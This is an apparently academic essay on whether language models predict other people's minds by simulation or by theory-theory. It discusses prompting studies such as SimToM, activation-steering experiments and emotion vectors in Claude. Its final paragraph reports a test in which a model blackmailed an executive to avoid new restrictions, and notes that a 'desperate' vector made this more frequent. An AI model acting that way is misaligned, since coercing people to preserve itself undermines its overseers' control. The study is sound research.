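Hurley's objection applies directly to language models. A weather program's successive states resemble those of the atmosphere by design, but the program computes each state from the last using equations that physicists discovered and programmers wrote down. People call this a simulation, but in the debate about mindreading it belongs with theory-theory, because the program works like Stich and Nichols's engineer, who calculates from aerodynamics.

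So janus's comparison of language models to physics fits theory-theory as well as simulation theory. A model that predicted each token by applying generalizations about people would still be a simulator in the sense that a weather program is. Simulation theory also requires a particular kind of mechanism, so the last step of the argument from personas doesn't follow.

Cuzzolin reports that some researchers who build mindreading software associate theory-theory with symbolic reasoning and simulation theory with learning from data. By that convention, every language model is a simulator because nobody wrote its rules by hand. But Gopnik and Wellman think children learn their theory from data too, so we can't tell which account is right from the fact that a model learned an ability.

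### What a model could reuse

Ana reuses a skill she had before she thought about this opponent. In a language model, at least three things could count as its "own" mechanism: the whole network, whatever produces the Assistant's choices, and a process that produces the choices of every persona.

If the mechanism is the whole network, every prediction is reuse, because the network has nothing else to predict with. By the same reasoning, people who predict others from memorized rules would be simulating them, since they use their own brains. The encyclopedia avoids this by taking a mechanism to be a particular structure, such as a part of the brain, and by distinguishing its main function from others it may take on. But a base model's main function is to predict text, which includes Mara's next line, so by this definition the prediction isn't reuse. The network as a whole is therefore either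 always reusing itself or never doing so, and neither answer explains how it predicts Mara.

The Assistant is a better candidate. It prefers some tasks to others, refuses some requests and plans how to fix a program, and some part of the network must produce these choices. Reuse would mean that the same part predicts what Mara will do from her wants and beliefs instead of the Assistant's, and that the result goes into a statement about Mara without guiding what the Assistant does. This is close to what Stich and Nichols described in people, and researchers can look for it by interfering with that part of the network.

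One difficulty, raised by theory-theorists, is that a network learns to predict other people before it decides anything itself. If post-training then builds the Assistant's choices out of the same components, the Assistant's decision-making reuses machinery for predicting others, rather than the other way around. The *Story Imprinting* experiments found an influence in this direction, from characters in stories to the Assistant.

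A simulationist can answer that it doesn't matter how the mechanism was learned, as long as the same mechanism now makes the model's own decisions and predicts those of others. That seems reasonable, but it gives up part of the theory's original appeal. Simulation was supposed to spare people from learning how others decide, and the network had to learn that anyway. This definition of a model's own mechanism also means that a base model without an Assistant can't simulate anyone, however well it predicts them.

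People who hold the simulator view would probably prefer the process behind every persona. Perhaps a network has one general way of getting from a character's wants and beliefs to a choice, and uses it for David, Mara and the Assistant. The network would use it mainly to write characters who are speaking and acting for themselves, and would reuse it when the Assistant answers a question about Mara, who isn't part of the conversation. To test this, researchers could change how the model writes Mara in a story and check whether the Assistant's answers about her change in the same way.

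A general procedure for working out what anyone will do from their wants and beliefs can also fairly be described as a theory of mind. In a person, such a procedure counts as simulation because she uses it first to make her own decisions. If a procedure is used equally for every character, there is much less reason to consider it anyone's own.

A network might also contain two copies of the procedure, one for the Assistant and one for everybody else. Jane Heal raised this possibility for people, as a problem for any definition of simulation that requires a shared mechanism. If a second mechanism followed the same principles as the first but took only pretend inputs, its results might still be simulations. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft thought that a single mechanism was more likely in people, partly because two would be wasteful. This argument is weaker for artificial networks, because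 several layers of a network often do similar work (Budding 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*).

### Learning to play and learning about players

In 1987 Daniel Dennett questioned whether simulation could work without a theory. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what she will do when the wind blows, her answer depends on what she knows about bridges. Dennett asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people are alike, so she can use her own mind to simulate another person's, but she has nothing similar to a bridge to use in the same way.

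Frank Jackson objected that the simulator would then have to assume that people are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. One reply is that simulation only requires that people be alike, whether or not the simulator assumes it. Similarly, salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, without any representation of that structure.

A language model is presumably more like Mara than a bridge is, but less like her than another person is. Nobody designed it to decide as people do, so any similarity in how it decides comes from training. It could still be simulating rather than using a theory. Ana had to learn chess too, perhaps partly from books, and she still simulates her opponent. Whether the model simulates depends on whether training taught it a way of deciding or information about how others decide.

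Two imaginary chess networks show the difference. A prediction network has learned to guess the next move from thousands of games between club players. A self-play network has learned as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself with a reward for winning. Both must predict what a club player would do in a given position. The self-play network can only choose a move for that side, as Ana did, so it will predict moves that are too strong for a club player. The prediction network will probably do better because it has learned which mistakes club players make, but it relies on information about club players instead of choosing a move itself.

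Pre-training makes a language model rather like the predictor, and reinforcement learning makes it more like the player. Current chat models have had plenty of both, so they have ways of deciding that they could reuse to predict others, but also a lot of information that might make reuse unnecessary.

The contrast can still break down. Suppose someone entered the predictor in a tournament and had it play whatever move it predicted was most likely. It would then choose its own moves with the mechanism it had learned for predicting other people's. An engineer who examined that mechanism could not determine from it alone whether to call it a skill or a theory.

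### The threat of collapse

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argued that the same problem arises for people, as long as both accounts are claims about hidden mechanisms. She imagined a person who carries a spare heart. To predict how a man's heart will respond when he climbs three flights of stairs, this person gives the spare heart suitable inputs and finds that it speeds up to 120 beats a minute.

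The spare heart looks like a clear case of simulation, but it also meets a leading definition of tacit theory, which Davies developed from a suggestion by Gareth Evans. According to this definition, someone tacitly knows a theory if each of its principles corresponds to a separate element inside them whose causal role matches the principle's logical role. If three conclusions depend on one principle, changing the matching element should alter those three conclusions and no others.

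The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each separately affect how it beats, and a good theory of hearts would have a separate principle about each. So the owner of the spare heart tacitly knows a theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, anyone who predicts others by running her own mind tacitly knows a theory of minds, and simulation theory becomes a kind of theory-theory. Philosophers call this the threat of collapse, and Davies and Stone discuss it in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*.

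Heal noticed two odd things about a theory held in this form. Its owner can't forget part of it, and it is bound to be true if the spare heart is like other hearts. What a language model has learned about people can be wrong, and further training can change one part of it and leave others intact. In these respects it is more like an ordinary tacit theory than like a spare heart.

Davies's definition of tacit knowledge helps create the threat, so his answer to it depends instead on what the simulator imagines. Suppose Mara wrongly believes that the airline will refund her by Friday. Her sister might imagine the thought "I believe that the refund will come by Friday" and go on to the thought "I intend to wait". Both thoughts are about mental states, so the mechanism that connects them could well embody a principle of psychology. Or her sister might imagine that the refund will come by Friday,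 and decide to wait. These thoughts are about refunds and what to do, and Davies argues that a mechanism that connects them doesn't embody a theory about minds.

The difference might show up midway through a network's computation. If the model works as Davies's simulator does, its activations should represent a refund on Friday much as they do when the refund is a fact. The model would then plan with the components it uses for its own plans, while something else tracks whose plan it is. If the model works from a theory, components that respond specifically to people's beliefs should produce most of the prediction.

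Heal was not convinced by Davies's solution. Unless the sister has lost track of who is who, she starts with the thought that Mara believes something and ends with the thought that Mara will do something. The whole process therefore still connects one psychological fact to another, whatever the sister imagines in between. Heal seems right about the process as a whole, but researchers can still look for Davies's distinction in the intermediate steps.

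The threat of collapse may depend on what the mindreader is predicting. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) argues that simulating theoretical reasoning, which means working out what is true, carries little risk. If Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television, anyone can predict his conclusion about Fido by thinking about dogs. But the paper finds the risk "very great indeed" for practical reasoning, if David Hume was right that actions come from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. This may be because a mechanism that combines desires and beliefs in this way has the same structure as the best-known principle of folk psychology, that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

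Stich and Nichols dealt with the problem by distinguishing the two views by where the theory is in the mind. They were willing to concede victory to simulation if people predict others with a theory that is also part of their own decision-making. Theory-theory would be correct only if the theory is somewhere else in the mind. Davies called this a heroic step for two defenders of theory-theory, who might then have to argue that people carry two copies of the same theory. Heal doubted that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on where the theory is.

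For a language model, however, the location matters in practice. If the Assistant predicts other people with the same mechanism it uses to make its own decisions, any training that changes how it decides may also change what it expects of its users and of other AIs. If the two mechanisms are separate, developers could change one without affecting the other.

### What a tacit theory would look like in a network

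Davies did not think that neural networks like those of 1990 could have tacit knowledge. Such a network represents the same word differently in different contexts, so "coffee" in "drinking coffee" has no exact counterpart in "a cup of coffee". He argued that, without a shared feature to respond to, no single element could handle every sentence about coffee. Budding replies that a language model places similar inputs close together and processes them in similar ways, which is enough for tacit knowledge.

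Her evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and others, who edited a language model called GPT-J to change single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The edited model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorized each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only one sentence. But later researchers found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the experiment doesn't establish where the model stores a fact.

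Researchers could apply the same test to knowledge of minds. If a network tacitly knows the principle that people are unaware of changes they haven't seen, the same component or group of components should produce that inference whether the story is about Sally's marble or Alice's food truck. If researchers disable it, the model should treat both characters as knowing what they missed, but still predict that hungry people will look for food. The divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found come close to fitting this description, though any principle they embody is about records in general.

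Finding a component that dealt only with minds would not rule out simulation, because the Assistant might also rely on that component to make its own choices. Researchers would have to check for this problem, known as the threat of collapse.

### Mixed accounts

Many philosophers now think that people use both simulation and theory. Some knowledge of others requires no simulation. If someone knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, she can infer that he is happy. But the rule has exceptions, such as when the dollar has fallen out of his crying sister's pocket. According to the encyclopedia, people may notice these exceptions by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place, so they could be using simulation to judge when the rule applies.

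Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later gave tacit theory the main role, with simulation as a frequent supplement, whereas Goldman gave the main role to simulation. In his model, a person simulates someone else's state, recognizes by introspection what kind of state it is, and then attributes it to the other person. A language model that reasons in writing could skip the introspection. If it writes a scene in which Mara looks at other flights, the Assistant can read her decision in the text.

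Heal argues that whether we use simulation or theory depends on what we are predicting. To predict that someone who wants sushi will ring the restaurant that delivers it, we only have to think about sushi and restaurants. To predict how a drug will affect that person's mood, we need information about the drug, because the mood won't follow from the person's reasons. Heal accepts that people know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. She doubts that they have a theory for predicting what a particular set of beliefs will lead to, because it would have to cover everything people can think about. It would also have to settle which facts matter in each case, a problem that people had failed to solve when they tried to write down rules for reasoning.

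Language models now judge what matters well enough to plan a journey or correct a proof. It would be surprising if training gave them a separate version of this ability just for predicting what people will conclude. This makes Heal's account attractive for models too, at least where the person is thinking sensibly.

Another mixed account builds on the persona research. In this account, the model uses general knowledge to choose a persona, then runs the persona to get its prediction. It infers what sort of person Mara is from her hard year of saving and her dislike of fuss, then produces what that sort of person would decide. These two stages match the two factors in Andreas's formula, and Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by an inference like the one in the first stage.

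The mixed account is weakest on what "running" a persona involves. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons & Dragons. Callum plays Cadenza the Bard, and Roberta can usually predict what Cadenza will do because both players have a similar folk-psychological model of him. If Callum also consults this model to decide what Cadenza does next, he is applying a theory throughout. A language model could perform Mara in the same way. The mixed account differs from theory-theory only if the language model runs the persona with a decision-making ability that it also uses for other purposes.

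The question was easier to answer for older AI systems, because people had designed their reasoning. Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* linked simulation theory to an existing AI technique for reasoning about others' beliefs. In *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) considered two approaches, one from theory-theory and one from simulation theory, for virtual characters used in firefighting and crisis management training. These characters had to take account of what other players knew and intended. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2012) returned to the comparison in a journal article.

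In software of this kind, a programmer can give a virtual firefighter a separate set of rules about what trainees do, or she can pass the trainee's presumed beliefs and goals to the code that makes the firefighter's own decisions. Anyone who reads the program can see which method she used. Cuzzolin finds that almost all mindreading systems still use only one of the two methods, and argues that they should combine them. A language model may already combine them, but no programmer wrote its methods as code that we could read to check.

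### What an experiment could check

Heal worried that studies of the brain might never settle the debate, and asked what would happen if the brain turned out to be "a great connectionist tangle inside our skulls". A language model is such a tangle, but researchers can change any part of it and run it again.

The table shows what each theory predicts. The simulation column assumes that the model predicts others with the process that makes the Assistant's choices, since this version of simulation theory differs most clearly from theory-theory. If the process instead belonged to all personas equally, a theory-theorist could claim many of the same results. A mixed account predicts the results in the theory column for how the model works out what someone is like, and those in the simulation column for how it then works out what that person will decide.

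The row about predicting oneself adapts Davies's point about people. Theory-theory treats one's own mind as one case among others, so the same errors should appear in predictions about oneself and about others. Simulation assumes knowledge of oneself, and extending that knowledge to others should introduce further errors.

| Experiment | Simulation | Separate theory | Neither, only general tools |
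|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the way the Assistant weighs its options | Predictions about others get worse too | Predictions about others hold up | Predictions get worse only if the damage affects general tools |
| Change what the Assistant likes | Predictions change, mainly for people whose tastes the prompt leaves open | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same |
| Teach the model a false rule about people but leave the Assistant's choices alone | Predictions mostly stay the same | Predictions follow the false rule, even in new situations | Predictions follow the rule only in texts like the training examples |
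| Ask the model to take someone's perspective | It helps by replacing the Assistant's information and aims with the other person's | It helps no more than a list of the relevant facts | It helps if the wording recalls familiar texts |
| Ask the Assistant to predict its own choices and other people's | It is better at predicting itself, and makes extra errors about others | It makes the same kinds of error about both | Its accuracy depends on how familiar the question is |
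| Look at which way its errors about others go | They lean towards what the Assistant would do | They lean towards stereotypes and other mistakes in the theory | They follow the wording and familiar plots |

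## Whether taking a character's perspective does the work

Perspective-taking means considering a situation using only another agent's information and aims. Simulation theorists see it as the first step in predicting someone, so researchers have tested whether language models predict better when asked to do it. They often do, but the reason is less clear. Taking a character's perspective involves leaving out what the character doesn't know and then thinking about what remains, and a model could do the first part by applying a rule.

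### Filtering the story

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents SimToM, a prompting method based on simulation theory. It uses two separate prompts. In the first, the model reads a story and identifies the events that a character, such as Sally, knows about. The second prompt contains only those events, so it no longer mentions Anne's box. The model receives it with the instruction "You are Sally" and answers the question.

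One of their tests was ToMI, a set of computer-generated stories much like the Sally-Anne task, with two possible answers to each question. On its false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74.25% when it reasoned step by step first, and 87.75% with SimToM. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the direct answers were biased toward the wrong option. On the simpler half of these questions, which concern one character's belief rather than a belief about a belief, GPT-4 scored 2% when it answered directly and 95% with SimToM. Its direct answers nearly always gave the object's real location, as did the children who failed the Sally-Anne task.

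SimToM helped less where the model already did well. BigTOM is a set of more natural stories that GPT-4 helped generate. GPT-4 scored 89% on BigTOM's false-belief questions when asked directly, 93% with step-by-step reasoning and 92% with SimToM.

### Pretending or following a rule

The second prompt looks a lot like simulation. The model receives pretend inputs and answers as it would with no other information, and the experimenter treats the answer as Sally's.

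But most of the mindreading happens in the first prompt, and the full wording of that prompt reads like a small theory. For ToMI, it includes the rules that characters know about everything they do and everything that happens in a room while they are in it, but not what happens there after they leave. For BigTOM, it begins "Imagine you are" and the character's name, but then gives an editing instruction that someone could follow without imagining anything. If the last sentence says that the character noticed the change, the model should copy out the whole story. Otherwise it should keep only what came before the change.

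After filtering, the shortened story usually states the answer, so there is little left to simulate. When Wilf and colleagues paid people to write the filtered versions, GPT-3.5 got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both ToMI and BigTOM. It got 81% on ToMI and 70.5% on BigTOM when it filtered the stories itself.

They also tried several other prompts with GPT-3.5. These are its scores on ToMI, including questions about characters who saw the object move and so have true beliefs:

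| Prompt | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67% | 54% |
| Question with the rules | 72% | 48% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 78% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with the rules | 79% | 48% |
| SimToM in one prompt | 59% | 60% |
| SimToM in two prompts | 81% | 51% |

Wilf and colleagues concluded that the rules do not give SimToM an unfair advantage. That fits the first two rows, where the rules made little difference. But when GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the rules raised its false-belief score from 34% to 79%, only two points below SimToM. For this model and these questions, a few generalizations about who knows what helped nearly as much as taking the character's perspective, as a theory-theorist would expect.

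The lower true-belief scores in the right-hand column suggest that the rules and SimToM both made GPT-3.5 more likely to give the old location, whether or not the character had missed the move. The trade-off was better for GPT-4. Compared with direct answers, SimToM lowered its true-belief score from 91% to 82% but more than tripled its false-belief score, so it did more than replace one bias with another.

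The one-prompt version asks the model to list what the character knows, then to "imagine you are" the character and answer from that list. It did worse on false beliefs than simply asking the question. Both versions tell the model that it is the character. The main difference is that the model can still read about Anne's move in the one-prompt version, so hiding that information seems to have mattered more than asking the model to imagine being the character.

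A simulationist can reply that people's own knowledge also wrongly affects their simulations of others, and that hiding it is a fair way to prevent this. That seems right, but on this account SimToM supplies good inputs to a simulation, and the experiment doesn't show that the model runs one. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of SimToM that puts the original story back into the second prompt, beside the model's notes on what the character knows. The original method leaves the story out of that prompt, so the paper's results are not a fair measure of it.

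Imagining oneself in someone's place often means adding information, whereas SimToM mostly removes it. Wilf and colleagues looked at 30 hand-picked questions that require adding information. One came from a blog post whose writer wondered why a romantic interest hadn't answered a message. GPT-3.5, writing as that person, suggested "other priorities such as schoolwork", which was right, although the post mentioned studying only in passing. In other cases, it made up the facts it based its answers on. These questions are much closer to predicting Mara's reaction to her cancelled holiday than the marble story is, but Wilf and colleagues did not score the answers.

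SimToM looks less impressive on more recent models. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen2.5-7B with OpenToM, whose questions cover characters' attitudes as well as the locations of objects. The score rose from 46% to 50%.

### Whose shoes

In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026) tested the invitation to take a character's perspective without any filtering. They used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Each reply began "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", with Sally's name replaced by that of the character in question. They chose conversations and stories in which no character misses a change in the world. The questions covered intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge as well as beliefs, and each had four options, so guessing would score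 25%.

| Model | Material | No set opening | "Let's think step-by-step" | Shoes opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Conversations | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Stories | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Conversations | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stories | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Conversations | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Stories | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

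The shoes opening scored highest in every row, though for two of the three models it gained only two or three points over no opening. Llama 3 8B gained ten or more points, but the step-by-step opening alone produced more than half of that gain. The same words worked less well as an instruction in the prompt. GPT-4o mini, which could not be prefilled, fell from 60.2% to 56.3% on the stories when prompted to step into the character's shoes.

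Shinoda and colleagues then removed the character's name from the prompt. In this comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 62.8% on conversations when the prompt included the name, 29.4% with "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and 16.2% with "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others". On stories, the scores were 63.2%, 43.0% and 28.8%. The researchers concluded that the name is probably needed to guide the model's thoughts.

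The drop is too large for that explanation. If the model had merely failed to take the right perspective, it should have scored about as well on conversations as it did with no set opening, which was 54.9%. Instead, it scored about at chance with one nameless opening and well below chance with the other, although the two mean the same thing. The nameless openings must have disrupted the replies in some other way, perhaps by leading the model to talk about empathy in general without choosing an option.

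A more informative test would use a prompt that names Sally without asking the model to take her perspective, such as "Let's list what Sally knows and wants." Theory-theory predicts that this would work as well as a perspective-taking prompt, while simulation theory predicts that it would work less well. "Let's think step-by-step" can't settle this because it doesn't mention Sally.

### Aoki and Kawahara's test

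Prompting experiments measure only a model's answers, but Aoki and Kawahara (2025), in *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, looked for perspective-taking in the activations. They reasoned that if a model predicts someone by simulating her situation, its activations while it reads about her should contain the activations it would have in that situation itself. They took the idea from mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it.

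They used BigTOM stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. The model has to choose between two lettered statements about what Noor believes is in the pitcher. Aoki and Kawahara had GPT-4o mini help to produce two second-person versions of each story:

- In one, "you" fill the pitcher with oat milk, and the text leaves out the swap. The right answer is "I believe the milk pitcher contains oat milk."
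- In the other, "you" see your coworker swap the milk, and the right answer is almond milk.

They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, at a chosen layer. Call these *x* for the original story about Noor, *y* for the version in which you know nothing of the swap, and *z* for the version in which you see it. They then looked for a matrix *W* that converts *x* into *y*, by minimizing

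Σᵢ ‖*W* *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

over the training stories. The first term measures how far the converted activations are from the real second-person ones. The second, with λ set to 0.0001, discourages large entries in *W*. The matrix acts as a translation from Noor's situation to yours.

A good translation would show only that the two sets of activations go together, so Aoki and Kawahara also carried out a causal intervention. For each test story they replaced *x* with new activations *x*′, chosen to minimize

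‖*W* *x*′ − *z*‖² + α‖*x*′ − *x*‖²

The first term pulls *x*′ towards activations that translate into "you saw the swap". The second keeps *x*′ close to the original, and α sets how close. If the model uses the second-person information to answer questions about Noor, its answer should change from oat milk to almond milk.

As a control, they repeated the experiment with *y* in place of *z*. Noor's story should already translate into *y*, so very few answers should flip, and any that do reveal errors in the translation. The net effect is the share of answers that flip in the main experiment minus the share that flip in the control, and a perfect result would be 1.

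The largest net effect was 0.23 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 0.20 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The models had answered 198 and 196 of the 200 original questions correctly, and Aoki and Kawahara kept a fifth of these for testing. That is about 40 stories per model, so the largest effects amount to a net nine stories for Llama and eight for Qwen. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory may partly explain how the models predict other minds, but they acknowledge that the effect is small and that the models may also use other methods.

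### What nine stories can show

Even "partly" may be too strong. Aoki and Kawahara tried 16 layers and 11 values of α on each model, which makes 176 combinations. The best of that many noisy results would probably look positive even if there were no real effect. Some combinations gave negative effects of four or five stories. However, Qwen's effect at layer 75 stayed between 0.10 and 0.20 over five neighbouring values of α, which chance would be less likely to produce.

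The matrix is also very large for the amount of data. These models have 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so *W* has about 67 million entries, fitted to fewer than 160 stories. A matrix of that size can fit so few examples almost perfectly even if the relation it finds is accidental. Mathematically, the intervention can only add or subtract mixtures of the activations from the training stories. Some of those mixtures may relate to perspective, but others may relate to which letter the model is about to choose, and with two options a modest change could be enough to flip the choice.

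The control only partly addresses this. Since *x* should already translate into something close to *y*, aiming at *y* barely moves the activations, while aiming at *z* moves them further. A larger change may flip more answers regardless of its direction. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help here. Sahin and colleagues made one when they changed the attention heads that detect outdated beliefs.

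The most serious problem is that the largest effects in both models appear late, at layer 75 of 80. In the closely related Llama 3 70B, Prakash and colleagues found that the activations at the end of the prompt carried the answer after layer 56. By layer 75, *x* and *y* may both encode little more than "oat milk", in which case the intervention only replaces that answer with "almond milk". Aoki and Kawahara removed the option letters from the second-person activations by averaging over both orders of the options, but this left the milk in the activations.

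They could check this with a text that has no perspective in it, such as a delivery note recording that the pitcher held oat milk, and ask the model what the note records. If activations from Noor's story translate into activations from the note just as well, and the intervention flips just as many answers, then the word "you" contributes nothing. Sahin and colleagues' experiments with photographs make that outcome quite plausible.

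If the effect survived all these checks, it would show that the model represents "Noor believes it is oat milk" much as it represents "you believe it is oat milk", and that it uses this shared information. Theory-theory predicts the same, because a general theory of belief applies to both you and Noor. Under the reuse definition, simulation also requires that the prediction come from the process behind the model's own beliefs or decisions. The effect wouldn't show this, because two computations can reach similar results through different processes.

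The second-person story also may not give the model a perspective of its own. The Assistant isn't a barista, so when it reads "You are working as a barista", the network may treat "you" as one more character. The experiment would then have compared two characters.

### Perspectives in written reasoning

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, though this text may not show how they reach the answer. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes take a character's perspective without being prompted. Given one story, Claude worked out that Ama probably didn't know Abi had gone home sick, because Ama had been in a rehearsal all morning.

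A model can refer to both a character's perspective and a generalization in the same piece of reasoning. When Claude reasoned about Adu's flower, it began one sentence with "From Adu's perspective" and then soon called the story a classic false-belief task. A simulationist could quote the first remark as support, and a theory-theorist could quote the second.

Explanations that follow an answer are even less reliable. De Haan and colleagues told Claude, with its reasoning mode off, that Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label "would override his memory". When the experimenters asked why, it changed its answer to toys and explained that "personal experience trumps labels". Claude gave a generalization to support each answer, so there is little reason to think that either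 generalization guided its answers.

Some models do well with little or no written reasoning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on stories about beliefs about beliefs. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, replies became 88% shorter while accuracy on the Hi-ToM test rose from 41% to 79%. Training the same model on the answers alone, with no written reasoning, gave 81% accuracy.

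Zhong and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Hi-ToM includes questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A rule that ignores Emma and Jack and gives the beans' location when Nathan left is right 95% of the time. A model that learned this rule would need neither a theory of minds nor a simulation, and would have little to write out.

On tests without such shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues found that reasoning in writing helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM by reinforcement learning, and it scored 89% when it reasoned in writing and 79% when it didn't. The two versions scored within a few points of each other on questions about whether one character believed an object was still in its original place. On questions about a character's attitude, the model scored 76% with written reasoning and 36% without it. This fits Andreas's point that a network can do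 only a limited amount of computation in a fixed number of layers, and suggests that written reasoning matters most for predictions like the one about Mara.

The reasoning a model writes out may still not be perspective-taking. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55% on Hi-ToM with multiple-choice options and 69% without them. With the options in view, R1 seemed to look for reasons to pick one of them, while without them it worked through the story in order. Gong and colleagues also found that most of R1's errors came in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and concluded that long deliberation hurts. But they limited replies to 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters, so some of those replies may have been cut off.

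Shinoda and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the shoes opening or the step-by-step opening led to reasoning that better explained the model's answer. The shoes opening tended to be preferred by a wider margin on the types of question where it also raised accuracy more. However, because the judge sees only the text, its verdicts can show whether the reasoning fits the answer, but not whether it produced the answer.

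Testing whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer requires changing that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, and made it continue from there. On school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer only 4% of the time, and otherwise ignored or corrected it. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it followed the altered step to a wrong answer 41% of the time. The written reasoning affected the answer much more when the problem was difficult for the model.

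Jia and Mu's method would suit mindreading, though they did not test it. Suppose a model's reasoning about Mara contains an imagined scene, in which she tells her sister it's fine, and a remark that proud people play down disappointments. A researcher could rewrite the scene so that Mara bursts into tears, or reverse the remark, and let the model continue. If only the change to the scene altered the prediction, the model must have relied on the scene. Jia and Mu say their test does not show whether written reasoning reflects the computation inside the network, so it would not reveal how the network came up with Mara's lines.

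## Whether a model uses the same representations for itself and for others

Researchers have to look at the network's activations to find out how it produced Mara's lines. If the network simulates Mara, it should predict her states and choices using some of the same mechanisms that produce the Assistant's own. In the 1990s neuroscientists found an apparent case of such sharing in monkeys, and simulation theorists soon cited it in support of their theory.

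### Mirror neurons

Mirror neurons inspired Aoki and Kawahara's test. In macaques, these neurons respond both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. They lie mainly in F5, an area of the premotor cortex, and in part of the parietal lobe. According to *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025), brain imaging points to a similar system in humans, with motor regions that are active during both action and observation.

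The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman with first linking mirror neurons to simulation theory, in 1998. On their view, a monkey that watches a hand close on a raisin enters part of the state it would be in if it were reaching for the raisin itself, and could work back from that state to the goal behind the movement. The monkey would then be reusing its motor system, whose main job is to move its own limbs, to interpret another's action.

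A monkey's mirror neurons might fire at the sight of a grasp because the monkey has already recognized it by other means. *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024) mentions a 2009 critique by Gregory Hickok, which holds that mirror systems may not cause understanding themselves but are part of larger systems that contribute to it. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) raises the possibility that the activity is an abstraction of the action and not a step in producing it. Most mirror neurons are insensitive to the fine details of a movement, so they are probably not a precise motor code. A cell that represents grasping, whoever does it, amounts to a concept of grasping, which a theory about what people reach for would also need.

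Researchers can answer Hickok's doubt in a language model with a causal intervention, but they will find it much harder to rule out that the model's representations of itself and of others share only a concept.

### Sarcastic people and a sarcastic Assistant

Interpretability researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of a model's activations from a few entries in a long list of "features". Marks and colleagues report that Adly Templeton and others used one to find features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features respond strongly to pre-training texts in which people show those traits. When the researchers added one of the features to the activations during a chat, the Assistant began to show that trait too.

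Similarly, the feature in GPT-4o that most strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues count such findings as evidence for their persona selection model, but they caution that features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a network learns later. If so, researchers would find reuse mainly because reused features are easier to interpret.

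These experiments show that the sarcasm feature affects what the Assistant does, but for other people they show only that the feature responds to their sarcasm. Suppose a researcher added the feature while the model was predicting David's reply to Linda, and the predicted reply became sarcastic. Theory-theory also predicts this result, because anyone who applies a theory of sarcastic people needs the concept of sarcasm. A doctor uses the same concept of fever for herself and her patients, and she can diagnose a fever without having one. The result therefore wouldn't show that the model was simulating David.

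### Whose anger

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 stories in which a character feels that emotion. To find a direction in the activations, or vector, for an emotion such as anger, they averaged the activations over the anger stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text.

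These vectors came from stories about other characters, but they also affect the Assistant's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the Assistant to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector as the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test where an AI can avoid new restrictions by threatening to expose an executive's affair, adding "desperate" made an earlier version of the model blackmail him more often.

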